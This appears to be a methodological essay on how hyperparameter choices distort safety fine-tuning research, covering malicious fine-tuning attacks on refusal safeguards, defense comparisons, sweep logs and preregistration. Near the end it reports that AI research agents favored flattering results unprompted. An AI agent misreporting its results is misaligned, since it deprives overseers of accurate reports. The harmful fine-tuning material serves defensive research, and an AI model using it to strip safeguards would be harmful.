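A limit on the attack settings is more useful when exceeding it would take an attacker more resources. Extra training steps take computing time, so a limit on steps is somewhat useful, though less so if the attacker can easily run ten times as many. Raising the learning rate takes no extra computing time. A claim that holds only below a certain rate is therefore very little help in predicting what a deliberate attacker could do, but it may be a good guide to what happens when ordinary developers fine-tune the model, since they tend to use conventional rates and aren't trying to break anything.

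Some defenses may deserve a claim of that narrower kind. Hossain and colleagues found that a defense called CRL made almost no difference against deliberate attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After harmless fine-tuning, however, the average harmfulness score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. These results offer some support for the modest claim that CRL reduces accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning.

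*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) follows some of this advice. It introduces PATCHER, which simulates attacks during training, as TAR does, but makes them longer. The main tests train all the weights of a small Qwen model for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, with 200 harmful examples among 800 mathematics problems. The paper gives the mean and standard deviation over five seeds, and further experiments vary the number of steps and the share of harmful data.

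The default attack has the same learning rate and batch size as the attacks that PATCHER rehearses, and its harmful examples come from the same collection, BeaverTails. In this attack, the harmful response rate on AdvBench was 18.2% with PATCHER, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. When the harmful examples came from a second collection, the rates were 37.1% and 70.4%. With a third collection, they were 71.4% and 76.1%, so most of PATCHER's benefit was gone even though the learning rate and number of steps hadn't changed.

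## Unequal tuning when a safety method is compared with a baseline

Many safety papers report that a new method does better than a baseline, such as ordinary fine-tuning or an earlier defense. Each method has its own hyperparameter settings, and the result depends on both sets. Tuning is unequal when researchers search for good settings for the new method but run the baseline at its defaults, or at settings that happen to favor the new method. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because researchers know their own method best and copying a baseline's published settings is normal practice.

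The earlier hypothetical sweep shows how large the effect can be. Its twelve settings averaged a harmful response rate of 20%, and the best was expected to score about 11.9%. Suppose a team runs this sweep on a "new" method that is identical to the baseline, and runs the baseline once at a random setting. The team should expect the new method to lead by about eight points. Fresh runs at both chosen settings would cut the expected lead to about five points. More seeds wouldn't remove those five points, because the team found a better setting for one of two identical methods.

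### Why a shared learning rate isn't neutral

The same learning rate can be nearly ideal for one method and far too low for another, because the best rate depends on the curvature of the error as a function of the weights, which can differ between methods. Researchers often train both methods at the same rate to make a comparison fair, but this can favor one of them.

With a single weight, the reason is easy to see. Let *x* be the weight's distance from its best value, and let the error be ½λ*x*², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λ*x*, so one step at learning rate η does this:

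*x*(new) = *x* − ηλ*x* = (1 − ηλ) × *x*

When the learning rate η is 1/λ, where λ is the curvature of the loss, a single step reaches the best value. A much lower rate gets there slowly. Above 2/λ, each step overshoots by more than the last and training breaks down. Ten times the curvature therefore calls for about a tenth of the learning rate. A real model's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The Hessian is the matrix that describes this curvature, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the sharpest direction, where training becomes unstable first. The best learning rate tends to be inversely proportional to that eigenvalue.

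In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured how loss curvature relates to the best learning rate for LoRA and several of its variants. The weights that LoRA adds come from multiplying two small matrices. Standard LoRA starts with one of the two at zero, and the PiSSA variant starts from the largest components of the original weights. On a small Qwen model, PiSSA began with about ten times LoRA's curvature and did best at about a tenth of LoRA's learning rate. The relation is only approximate, since two other variants had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but a best rate only about 18 times lower.

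The table shows how well another small model, Gemma-3-1B, solved math problems after training with each method at a batch size of 64. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.8% | 15.5% |
| 2 × 10⁻³ | 13.3% | 9.6% |

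A paper that trained both methods at 2 × 10⁻⁵ would report that PiSSA was half as good again as LoRA. At 1.1 × 10⁻³, a paper would report a clear win for LoRA. Both papers would have held the learning rate equal. At their best rates the methods differ by 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs. (Each peak is the best of twelve learning rates, so luck inflates it a little, but it should inflate both by a similar amount.)

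### What happened when researchers tuned every method

Lee and colleagues compared standard LoRA with nine variants, many of which had been reported to bring large improvements. The PiSSA paper, for example, had reported a gain of around 10% on grade-school mathematics. When the researchers searched learning rates across three orders of magnitude on the small Qwen model, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of one another. They tested LoRA and four of the variants more widely, on models with up to 13 billion weights, and the best scores were mostly within one or two points. The top method depended on details such as the rank.

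They also checked how 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants had treated the standard LoRA baseline. Of these, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. Only one paper varied the learning rate, batch size and rank. Many of the papers that did tune gave only the best result, so readers can't tell whether the search covered the best range for each method.

To arrive at the figure of 46, Lee and colleagues counted a learning rate as tuned only if a team had tried at least three values for standard LoRA on a modern type of language model. A team that tried two values counts as not tuning, as does one that tuned only its own method. The audit therefore shows that thorough tuning of the baseline was uncommon, but not that 46 teams gave their own method an advantage, let alone that they meant to.

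*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 20 variants. Its experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems at eight learning rates. At the lowest rate, 10⁻⁶, many variants beat standard LoRA, and LoRA-GA scored 64.06% to LoRA's 52.82%. At 10⁻⁴, the best variant scored 75.59% and LoRA 75.51%, a difference of one problem out of 1,319. The paper's explanation is that LoRA's gradients are small at the start, so it learns too little at a low rate. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times larger, which helps only until the learning rate is high enough for LoRA too. The study used one random seed, so it can't rank methods that are this close.

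Other shared settings can also favor one method. When He and colleagues raised the batch size to 256, LoRA's score fell from 72.71% to 65.28%, while LoRA-GA still performed well. But LoRA-GA fell from 72.02% to 51.33% when they turned on dropout, which randomly ignores some of the inputs during training. A team that used dropout for every method to make the comparison fair would have concluded that LoRA-GA performs very poorly.

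A variant that does well over a wide range of settings has an advantage for that reason alone, particularly for a developer who can do only one or two runs. But a paper that relies on this advantage should claim that its method is easier to tune, and show results across the range. Some differences also remain after tuning. Lee and colleagues mention a variant called LoRA-One whose developers swept the learning rate thoroughly and still found an advantage of about 2%.

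### A verdict that depends on the setting

Unequal treatment can also affect comparisons between datasets. LIMA is a set of 1,000 instructions and answers that people carefully selected for quality. In *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used a much cruder method, keeping the 1,000 longest examples in Alpaca. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on the long Alpaca examples won 46.3% of comparisons with the LIMA model, lost 28.3% and tied the rest.

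Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, repeated the comparison between LIMA and the Alpaca examples on Llama-2-7B at sixteen settings, combining two common values for each of four hyperparameters (learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of epochs). They point to five settings at which a researcher could report that the Alpaca examples were better, and two that would favor LIMA. At each of these seven settings, one dataset did better on all three sets of test questions.

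The result of the comparison can change because a poor setting doesn't hurt the models trained on each dataset equally. On one set of 180 questions, Moon and colleagues compared the model trained at each setting with a model trained on the same dataset at a reference setting. At one of the two settings that favored LIMA, the LIMA model beat its reference version 61 times and lost 109 times, while the Alpaca model won 30 times and lost 145.

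The best settings Moon and colleagues found used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, batches of 256 and 15 epochs. With these settings, the Alpaca examples were arguably better. This supported the original conclusion, which they say they don't dispute. But few people trained this way. Of ten earlier papers that trained Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 examples, seven stopped after three epochs. The learning rates in those ten papers varied by a factor of five and the batch sizes by a factor of sixteen, usually without an explanation. Using a second model didn't solve the problem, because the results for Mistral-7B also depended on the settings.

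### Evidence from safety methods

The three studies above measured capability or general helpfulness, but not whether a model refused harmful requests. The same mechanism should apply to safety methods, since they can also change the best learning rate, but the size of the effect may differ.

Poor tuning normally lowers a baseline's score on a mathematics test, but it can raise the score on a safety test, because a model that has barely learned the new task has also had little chance to lose its refusals. Researchers comparing safety methods therefore have to check both task performance and safety, and unequal tuning can distort either score.

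Tuning can change which method looks better. A hypothetical defense with a harmful response rate of 8% would beat the default run of Kwak and colleagues (15.96%) but lose to their tuned one (4.62%). Booster also did much better after tuning in one of the tests by Hossain and colleagues. But unequal settings won't always change the order, since the ranking of methods in the *SPQR* benchmark stayed the same when the learning rate changed.

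Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, compared several well-known defenses directly. Their own method limits the share of safety examples on which the model may get noticeably worse, and corrects any training step that would break that limit. They gave three models additional safety training and then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The table gives results for Qwen-3.5-4B when the harmless half was math problems. The fine-tuned results are averages over three seeds.

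| Method | Harmful responses | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Fine-tuning, no defense | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Vaccine | 69.7% | 37.8% |
| Booster | 71.5% | 42.7% |
| Lisa | 53.2% | 29.0% |
| SaLoRA | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| New method | 36.0% | 26.7% |

With the new method, the model's harmfulness stayed close to its level before fine-tuning, and the model still learned some mathematics. With SafeLoRA and AsFT, the model was about as safe but learned no mathematics. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that these two methods look safe only because they degrade the model.

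The methods were not tuned equally. All of them used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab copied the rival defenses' other hyperparameters from the original papers where they could, but they describe a hyperparameter search for their own method. They disclose all of this, and they used one configuration of their method throughout the main experiments instead of picking a new one for each task. Still, a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from the methods and how much from the tuning. A version of SafeLoRA that altered fewer layers might have preserved more of the model's mathematical ability, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues had already found that SafeLoRA's results depend on its settings.

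It is also unclear why Vaccine and Booster both left this model more harmful than fine-tuning with no defense did. They may fail when half the data is harmful, or the copied settings may not suit this model. Booster left the larger Qwen-3.5-9B less harmful than undefended fine-tuning did on all three tasks, so its performance depends on the model. Only a hyperparameter search on each model would show whether better settings could make Booster effective.

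Whether a shared fine-tuning learning rate is fair also depends on who would choose it in practice. Vaccine and Booster act before fine-tuning, and whoever trains the model afterward chooses the rate, so testing each method and its baseline at the same rate makes sense, although one rate isn't enough. SaLoRA and Lisa change the fine-tuning itself, so the learning rate is part of the method and a fair comparison would tune it.

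### When a search could support either answer

Cooper and colleagues formalize the problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether algorithm J beats algorithm K. The researcher picks ranges of settings, searches them, and applies a rule to draw a conclusion from the results. Cooper and colleagues call this procedure deceptive if it could lead to the conclusion that J beats K with some ranges or seeds and that J does not beat K with others.

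They make "could" precise by imagining a demon that wants to mislead the researcher. The demon can choose any permitted range and seed, run as many searches as it likes within an average time *t*, and erase results before showing the rest. Write ◇ₜ for "the demon can bring this about within time *t*", B for "the researcher concludes that", and *p* for "J beats K". The procedure is safe from deception if

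not (◇ₜ B*p* and ◇ₜ B(not *p*))

The demon represents the worst case, but Cooper and colleagues stress that well-meaning researchers can end up in the same position by accident. In the Gemma results, for example, PiSSA beats LoRA by 20.7% to 17.5% if the search only covers learning rates up to 2 × 10⁻⁴, but LoRA wins by 20.5% to 19.1% if the search starts at 6.3 × 10⁻⁴.

Cooper and colleagues use the optimizer comparison described earlier as their example. Adam lost to simpler methods until they also tuned ε, a constant in the denominator of the formula Adam uses to rescale each update. When ε is very large, it far outweighs the rest of the denominator, and Adam behaves much like one of the simpler methods. A wide enough search should therefore let Adam at least match them, while a search that leaves ε at its default rules this out from the start.

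Significance tests don't protect against this kind of error, because they compare the gap between two methods with the random variation between runs, with the search ranges fixed. If Adam's ε stays at its default, more seeds will only make the researcher more certain that Adam loses at that default. The test also can't treat the choice of range as another source of random variation, because researchers don't draw their ranges at random from any known distribution.

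As a remedy, Cooper and colleagues propose a defended version of random search:

1. Choose a distribution of settings, draw *K* × *R* settings from it at random, and train a model at each.
2. Divide the runs into *R* groups of *K*.
3. Draw a conclusion from each group separately, as if it were the whole study.
4. Accept the conclusion only if all *R* groups agree. Otherwise, conclude nothing.

A lucky setting can decide one group, but it can't decide all of them. Cooper and colleagues prove that the procedure is safe from deception if

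*R* ≥ √(*t* × e^(γ*K*) / *K*)

where γ limits how much the permitted search distributions can differ from one another. The honest researcher's costs grow only with the square root of the demon's time, but they grow very quickly with γ. Suppose the demon can afford 1,000 runs and each group has ten. If no setting is more than about 10% likelier under one permitted distribution than under another (γ = 0.1), the researcher needs 17 groups, or 170 runs. If the difference can reach about 65% (γ = 0.5), the researcher needs 122 groups, or 1,220 runs, which is more than the demon has. These figures are for a single algorithm, so comparing two would take more.

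The proof also doesn't determine which ranges to permit. If one researcher fixes ε and another searches over it, γ is infinite and the guarantee doesn't apply, yet this was the choice that changed the optimizer result. Cooper and colleagues first ran a rough search, shifting the range of ε until Adam's performance began to worsen. They recommend doing this generally, because a range that extends past the peak in performance is unlikely to have missed it.

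Their experiment used a looser version of the defense that doesn't require unanimity, so the proof doesn't cover it directly. They trained 200 models with each of three optimizers, repeatedly drew small samples of the results, and took the majority verdict in each sample. In about 79% of 10,000 repetitions, the verdict was that the simplest optimizer did not beat Adam. A researcher who required 75% agreement would accept that conclusion, but one who required 80% would conclude nothing. Even the strict version guarantees only that the procedure couldn't have supported both answers, and its answer may still be wrong.

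### What to do when full tuning costs too much

One objection to tuning every baseline fully is that it takes too much compute. The main results of Entesari and Fazlyab cover three models, three tasks, three seeds and eight methods that need their own training, or about 216 fine-tuning runs. Trying eight learning rates in each case would take more than 1,700 runs.

Teams can partly address unequal tuning by searching with fewer runs. Lee and colleagues found that the learning rate mattered far more than the batch size. With PiSSA on Gemma, changing only the batch size at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ gave at most 16.1%, while tuning the learning rate gave about 20.6% at any of three batch sizes. A team with little money can therefore fix the batch size at a small or medium value and spend its runs on the learning rate. It can also start from published results. LoRA-GA needed a learning rate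 less than a tenth of LoRA's on both models Lee and colleagues tested it on, so a search for its best rate can begin in that range.

A team can also give each method an equal tuning budget, even if that budget is small. If the new method gets six runs, the baseline also gets six, and the team uses the same rule to select the best setting for each. In a safety comparison, the team might choose the setting with the lowest harmful response rate among those whose task accuracy is within a stated margin of the best. The learning rate ranges may need to differ, because six learning rates around PiSSA's peak could all be too low for LoRA. Equal budgets also give each method a similar number of chances to score well by luck, although a noisier method will still benefit more.

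Equal tuning can mean equal numbers of runs or equal computing time, and the two may differ greatly. In tests by He and colleagues, a variant called LoRAMoE took 36.5 hours to train and standard LoRA took 4.7, so a team could try nearly eight LoRA settings in the time of one LoRAMoE run. Entesari and Fazlyab's method takes roughly twice as long per step as ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers should report which measure they held equal. They should also count the runs they made while developing the new method, which may far outnumber those in the final sweep. If tuning can't be equal, it's safer to tune the baseline more, since the new method would then have to win despite less tuning.

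A team that can't tune hyperparameters can still make a narrower claim, such as "At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, with each baseline at its published settings, our method gave fewer harmful responses." That result is useful, and it may be enough for a developer who plans to use those settings. Moon and colleagues accept established configurations as a reasonable choice when researchers can't search for the best one, provided the researchers justify that choice. But a team that claims one method is safer than another without specifying settings needs evidence that the other method had a fair chance to do well.

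## Disclosing every configuration and releasing sweep logs

Readers can't tell how researchers arrived at a headline setting, or how hard they tuned a baseline, unless the paper describes the whole search. A full description includes:

- the search space, meaning every value or range the researchers tried for each hyperparameter, and the values they held fixed
- the number of runs they started, including unfinished ones
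- any pilot runs, and which scores the researchers looked at before settling on the final search space
- the selection rule, and the data they used to apply it
- the number of seeds at each setting, and whether a reported score is a single run, an average or the best of several
- the stopping rule, both for each run and for the sweep as a whole
- runs that diverged (training broke down) or that the researchers discarded, with the reasons
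- the results at every setting, for task performance as well as safety.

### A model disclosure

Suppose a team develops a defense that is meant to preserve refusals while a model learns mathematics. The team tries four learning rates and three step counts. The usual one-line report would be something like this:

> We fine-tuned with our defense at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for 500 steps, and the model answered 6% of harmful requests.

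A full disclosure of the same hypothetical sweep could read:

> We trained one model at each combination of four learning rates and three step counts (12 runs), with a batch size of 32, one seed and a learning rate that decayed linearly to zero. Each step count was a separate run. We fixed this grid before the first of the 12 runs and added nothing to it afterward. Earlier, we made four pilot runs of 250 steps at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. All four models wrote gibberish, so we left those rates out. We did not measure safety in the pilots. One run in the grid diverged at step 610, and we did not retry it. Another stopped at step 140 because a machine failed, and we restarted it with the same seed. We considered only settings within two points of the best accuracy on held-out math problems, and chose the one with the lowest harmful response rate on 300 development prompts. We then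 trained at that setting with three new seeds and tested on 300 new prompts. The harmful response rates were 8%, 9% and 10%, and our main result is the average, 9%. In total, we started 20 runs.

The table that goes with it gives the harmful response rate at each setting, with math accuracy in brackets.

| Learning rate | 250 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 5% (48%) | 6% (55%) | 8% (60%) |
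| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7% (56%) | 6% (62%) | 12% (63%) |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 11% (61%) | 17% (63%) | 24% (64%) |
| 10⁻⁴ | 19% (62%) | 31% (61%) | Diverged |

The one-line version is accurate but misleading. Someone who repeats the headline setting should expect about 9%, not the published 6%. A developer who ignores safety and picks the most accurate model will get 24%, four times the published figure. The highest rate in the grid is 31%, so the defense can't support a worst-case claim within this range.

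The full version also addresses suspicions readers might have about the team's choices. The team passed over the lowest rate in the grid (5%) because that model had learned little mathematics. It dropped the high learning rates because the models wrote gibberish, not because the defense failed. Readers can also use the table to estimate the expected best result for a smaller search budget. They still can't see how much each cell would vary with a new seed, since the team ran most cells only once.

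If the table doesn't fit in the main text, a team could put it in an appendix and add a sentence beside the main result: "We chose this setting from 12; rates ranged from 5% to 31% across the 11 that finished."

### Specification curves and multiverse analysis

A table works for two hyperparameters but becomes hard to read with five or six. Psychologists have developed two ways to show the results of many reasonable choices at once. One is the specification curve, which plots the results from lowest to highest and marks below each point the choices that produced it. For the hypothetical sweep, the curve would rise from 5% to 31%. The marks would show that the five lowest rates all came from learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ or less, and the four highest from 5 × 10⁻⁵ or more.

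In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the reasonable options for every decision, combine them in every possible way, and repeat the study for each combination. The psychologists who introduced the method reanalyzed a disputed study of how women's menstrual cycles and relationship status affect their political preferences. They found that the result depended heavily on these choices, particularly on who counted as "single".

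Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, adapted the method to machine learning, where researchers can't try every combination because a learning rate can take any value in a range. They proceeded as follows:

1. Spread an initial set of runs over the search space.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts the score at every untried setting and how uncertain each prediction is.
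3. Choose the next runs where they would most reduce the total uncertainty over the whole space.
4. Repeat until the results are clear enough to answer the question.

Ordinary tuning programs concentrate on settings that are likely to score well, so even the full log of a search can give a poor picture of the other settings. When Bell and colleagues tuned a simple tumor classifier this way, they seemed to find a single region of good settings. When they instead spread the same number of runs out to reduce uncertainty, they found that the region was part of a long plateau.

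Their main example was the dispute over the Adam optimizer. They compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, varying the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 1 and Adam's constant ε from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴. SGD performed better over a wide band of learning rates and Adam performed better outside it, although the results at the high end were less certain. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the gap between the optimizers, and ε for almost none.

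Cooper and colleagues had found that tuning ε closed the gap, perhaps because they tried values above 10⁻⁴, the largest that Bell and colleagues tested. Even a multiverse analysis depends on someone deciding which values are reasonable. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* calls such analyses inadequate as a safeguard against p-hacking, because researchers still choose which checks to run.

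The share of settings that favor a result can also mislead, because it depends on which settings the researchers chose to include, just as an average over attacks depends on which attacks are on the list. Readers should look at which settings give which results instead of counting the favorable ones.

### What conferences ask authors to report

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. In the 2026 version, authors must say whether the paper gives the hyperparameters and explains how they were chosen. Under the guidelines for another item, authors should disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on preliminary or failed runs, but they don't have to give the results of those runs. Authors can generally answer "no" to a question if they justify it.

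The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is less specific. In its 2026 author instructions, it encourages authors to submit code and says that reproducibility will count in its decisions. The 2026 review form covers whether experiments are well designed and support the claims, but has no separate item on hyperparameter searches. In its more detailed 2024 guidelines, ICML asked authors to report hyperparameters, how they chose them, error bars and compute, but not unsuccessful runs.

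The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) make the strongest request. The *Responsible NLP Research checklist* from ACL Rolling Review, their shared reviewing system, tells authors to report the results of hyperparameter tuning "even if they were stopped early or didn't lead to your best results". Authors should also say which dataset they used to choose the settings, estimate the compute for all experiments, and make clear whether a score is a single run, an average or a maximum. Here too, a justified "no" isn't grounds for rejection, so the request is closer to a strong recommendation than a requirement.

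In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analyzed answers to an earlier ACL checklist from 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Fewer than half of the authors said they had reported the number of search trials. Part of the shortfall is legitimate, since 22% marked every hyperparameter question as not applicable.

The answers may also be too favorable, because authors filled in the checklist themselves. Submissions with more "yes" answers were generally accepted more often, but those that answered "yes" to everything had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below their conference's average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors answered "yes" just to get through the form. They also cite a check at NeurIPS in 2019, where 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code but reviewers found it in only 27.7%.

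Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the checklist answers so that readers could hold authors to them. The ACL conferences have since started publishing them. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers now include the completed checklist as an appendix, and misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

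None of these figures measures how often authors report unsuccessful tuning runs, and evidence on other kinds of disclosure isn't encouraging. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security, 14 of them about the safety of generative AI. They looked for nine common problems, such as test data leaking into training. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems they had.

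### What a sweep log can and can't prove

A sweep log would let readers check a paper's disclosure against the actual runs. Cooper and colleagues define a log as a record of all the choices and measurements made during a hyperparameter search. It includes the total time and everything needed to repeat the search, which means the code, the random seed, the search ranges and all the results.

Their imaginary demon can erase some logs and present the others. The remaining entries may all be genuine, and anyone who repeats those runs will get the same results. A released log is therefore good evidence of what the researchers ran, but it doesn't show that they left nothing out. Several safeguards can make omissions harder to make or easier to notice.

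| Safeguard | What it can reveal | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Software that creates an entry when each run starts | Failed and abandoned runs | Runs started outside the software |
| Sequential run numbers | Deleted entries | A second project with its own numbering |
| Timestamps from an outside server | Whether the selection rule came before the results | Runs that nobody logged |
| Hashes deposited in advance | Changes made after the deposit | Anything left out before the deposit |
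| Compute totals | Large amounts of unreported training | Small runs, or training on other machines |

A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. Researchers can link the entries of a log by including the previous hash in each new one:

*h*ᵢ = hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entry *i*)

If a team deposits the latest hash from its sweep log with a public registry every week, it commits itself to everything logged so far without revealing any of it. When the team releases the log, anyone can recalculate the hashes. Deleting a run would change every later hash, so the log would no longer match the deposits. A team could still keep two logs and release the one it prefers. Requiring every deposit to appear under one public project name would make this harder.

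Hashes can also identify the exact version of a model, dataset or test program. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, note that a version label such as "latest" can be moved to a different file, whereas a hash always refers to the same contents. None of the eight agent benchmark papers they scored gave a hash for the software environment used in testing.

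Readers can compare a team's total compute with the compute its disclosed runs need. The 20 runs in the model disclosure come to 9,250 training steps. If 1,000 steps take two hours on one graphics processor (GPU), the runs need 18.5 GPU-hours. If the team was billed for 60 GPU-hours, the other 41.5 would be enough for about 41 more runs at the headline setting. Testing and debugging could also account for those hours, so the gap is a reason to question the team, not proof that it hid anything. Authors who fully answer the compute item on the NeurIPS checklist already provide most of the information needed for this comparison.

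Full public sweep logs appear uncommon, and the closest examples come from outside safety fine-tuning. In their study of batch sizes and learning rates, Bell and colleagues report that 9 of 224 runs failed to converge and another 115 didn't reach 99% accuracy on the training data. They excluded both groups from the analysis but marked them on their plots. They also report that all the models trained on one of the three datasets scored 1% or less on the test. A reader who saw only the 100 remaining runs couldn't have known how often training went wrong.

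The other example is *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, which tests 20 language models with 11 configurations on two tasks. The paper includes the result for every combination, with blanks where a model failed to give valid answers, and the researchers have released their data and configurations. These results come from tests rather than training runs, but a fine-tuning paper could use the same format.

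Logs matter more when AI agents run the experiments, because an agent can launch far more runs than a person tuning by hand. If all settings are equally good and their scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, choosing the best of 100 settings instead of 12 raises the expected selection inflation from 4.9 to 7.5 points. Agents may also favor flattering results unprompted, as Luo and colleagues found with two automated research systems. But agents start every run through software, which can automatically record each one, including abandoned ones. People only need to make sure that the agent can't edit the record or start unrecorded runs.

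### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing a research plan before collecting the data. Readers can then compare the paper with the plan and see which choices preceded the data. For a sweep, the plan would give the search space, the selection rule, the test prompts and the scoring method.

Bell and Kampman also recommend registered reports, in which a journal reviews the question and methods before the experiments begin and agrees to publish whatever the result. This removes much of the incentive to search for a favorable setting. It could also save compute, because reviewers can point out a poor search range before the researchers start any runs. But they note that a preregistered study still tests only one of the many possible combinations of choices, so its result can apply to a single setting even when nothing was selectively reported.

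Preregistration works best when the data can't exist yet. This is a problem for studies that use language models to label text, because a researcher can try fifty prompts in private, register the one that worked and run it again. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (June 2026) proposes testing the plan on a model that hasn't come out yet. The researcher settles the procedure on existing models, registers it with exact criteria for which future models are eligible, and runs the analysis on the first eligible model released afterward.

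The researchers tested this on two questions with known answers: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none), and how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories (half the time). A configuration counted as a successful hack if its answer was at least three percentage points too high. On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed in the first task and 32 of 44 (73%) in the second. The researchers then registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on the next eligible one, which came out six days later.

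The published tables suggest that many of these hacks happened by chance. In the food diary task, 44 of the 184 valid results (24%) crossed the threshold, and 27% of hacks carried over to the next model. A configuration that had just produced a false result was therefore hardly more likely than any other to produce one again. With only 100 diary pairs, a three-point error can easily happen by chance, and testing on a fresh sample would probably have exposed many of the hacks too. In the peer review task, 12% of valid results crossed the threshold but 26% of hacks carried over, so some configurations seem to have had a lasting effect there.

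Fine-tuning is different because researchers can get fresh data from new seeds and prompts without waiting for another company's release. But fresh runs don't undo a favorable choice of setting, and the team could have run the whole sweep in private before registering. Using the next eligible open-weight model to be released would help, since nobody can check in advance which learning rate will make a defense look good on a model that isn't available yet.

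A team that tried this should register a tuning procedure rather than a single learning rate, because the best rate can change between models. The hypothetical team could commit to its 12-setting grid, selection rule, prompts and scoring method, and define an eligible model by its developer, size and license. The average wait in the labeling study would have been 14.5 days, but that was for any major release by four companies. A fine-tuning team with narrower criteria might wait longer.

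A failure on the new model would also be hard to interpret, because the original result may have come from selection or the new model may have had different safety training. For a claim about one existing model, fresh runs on that model are still the better test. Preregistering for the next model suits broader claims, such as the claim that a defense works on open models in general.

### Objections to full disclosure

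People usually worry first about the resources that disclosure requires. Reporting runs that a team has already made takes no further training, and a log file takes up little space. The model disclosure does include new runs, but they account for only 1,500 of its 9,250 steps. A multiverse analysis can take much more compute, so it makes sense for claims that many people will rely on, or for small models on which the runs need little compute.

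Papers can disclose every configuration without cluttering the main text. ACL Rolling Review allows large tables of search results in an appendix, and NeurIPS sets no page limit on technical appendices. The main text needs only the number of settings, the selection rule and the range of results. However, NeurIPS says that experiments critical to the main claims belong in the paper itself, so if a defense fails at a common learning rate, reporting that only in a spreadsheet isn't adequate.

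Some researchers object that they can't plan exploratory work and that logging every false start would make them look careless. They can log exploratory runs without planning them, by labeling each one "pilot" and noting what they were trying to learn. The example disclosure covers four pilots in a few sentences. The second worry is reasonable, because a paper with one clean result may seem stronger than a paper with 12 mixed ones. NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review both say they will instruct reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations, which should help if reviewers follow the instruction.

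One objection specific to safety research is that a log of harmful fine-tuning could help attackers by listing the settings that break a safeguard fastest. Releasing metrics is much less dangerous than releasing the harmful training data or the resulting model. A public log can give each run's configuration, seed, harmful response rate and task accuracy, along with hashes of the dataset and weights. The team can keep the dataset and weights private or share them only with approved researchers, who can check the files against the hashes. This is compatible with the NeurIPS checklist, which calls for safeguards such as access restrictions for released models with a high risk of misuse.

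Under this arrangement, outsiders can't check the scoring without seeing the model's responses. A team could reduce this problem by letting an independent group score a sample of the responses.

For an open-weight model, publishing the settings probably gives an attacker little help, because anyone who can fine-tune the model can also run a short sweep. It could help more if the settings reveal a new attack that takes little compute and works on a model many people already use. In that case, the team could delay releasing those log entries until the developer has had time to respond. It should still say how many runs it is withholding, why, and whether any of them would change the paper's main claim.

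## How reviewers can detect a cherry-picked setting

Full sweep logs appear to be uncommon, so reviewers usually have to judge a headline setting from the paper alone. They can look for signs that the result may depend on the setting, then ask the authors for the missing information. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, which may well be correct.

### Signs in the paper

The easiest sign to notice is an unusual learning rate or step count with no reason given. Reviewers can compare a learning rate with those earlier papers used for the same kind of model and training method. The attack search by Hossain and colleagues gives a rougher yardstick. It drew rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, with each factor of ten equally likely, and most published rates fall within that range. Unusual values can also have ordinary explanations. A random search will produce rates like 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, and 390 steps is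 one epoch of 50,000 training examples at a batch size of 128.

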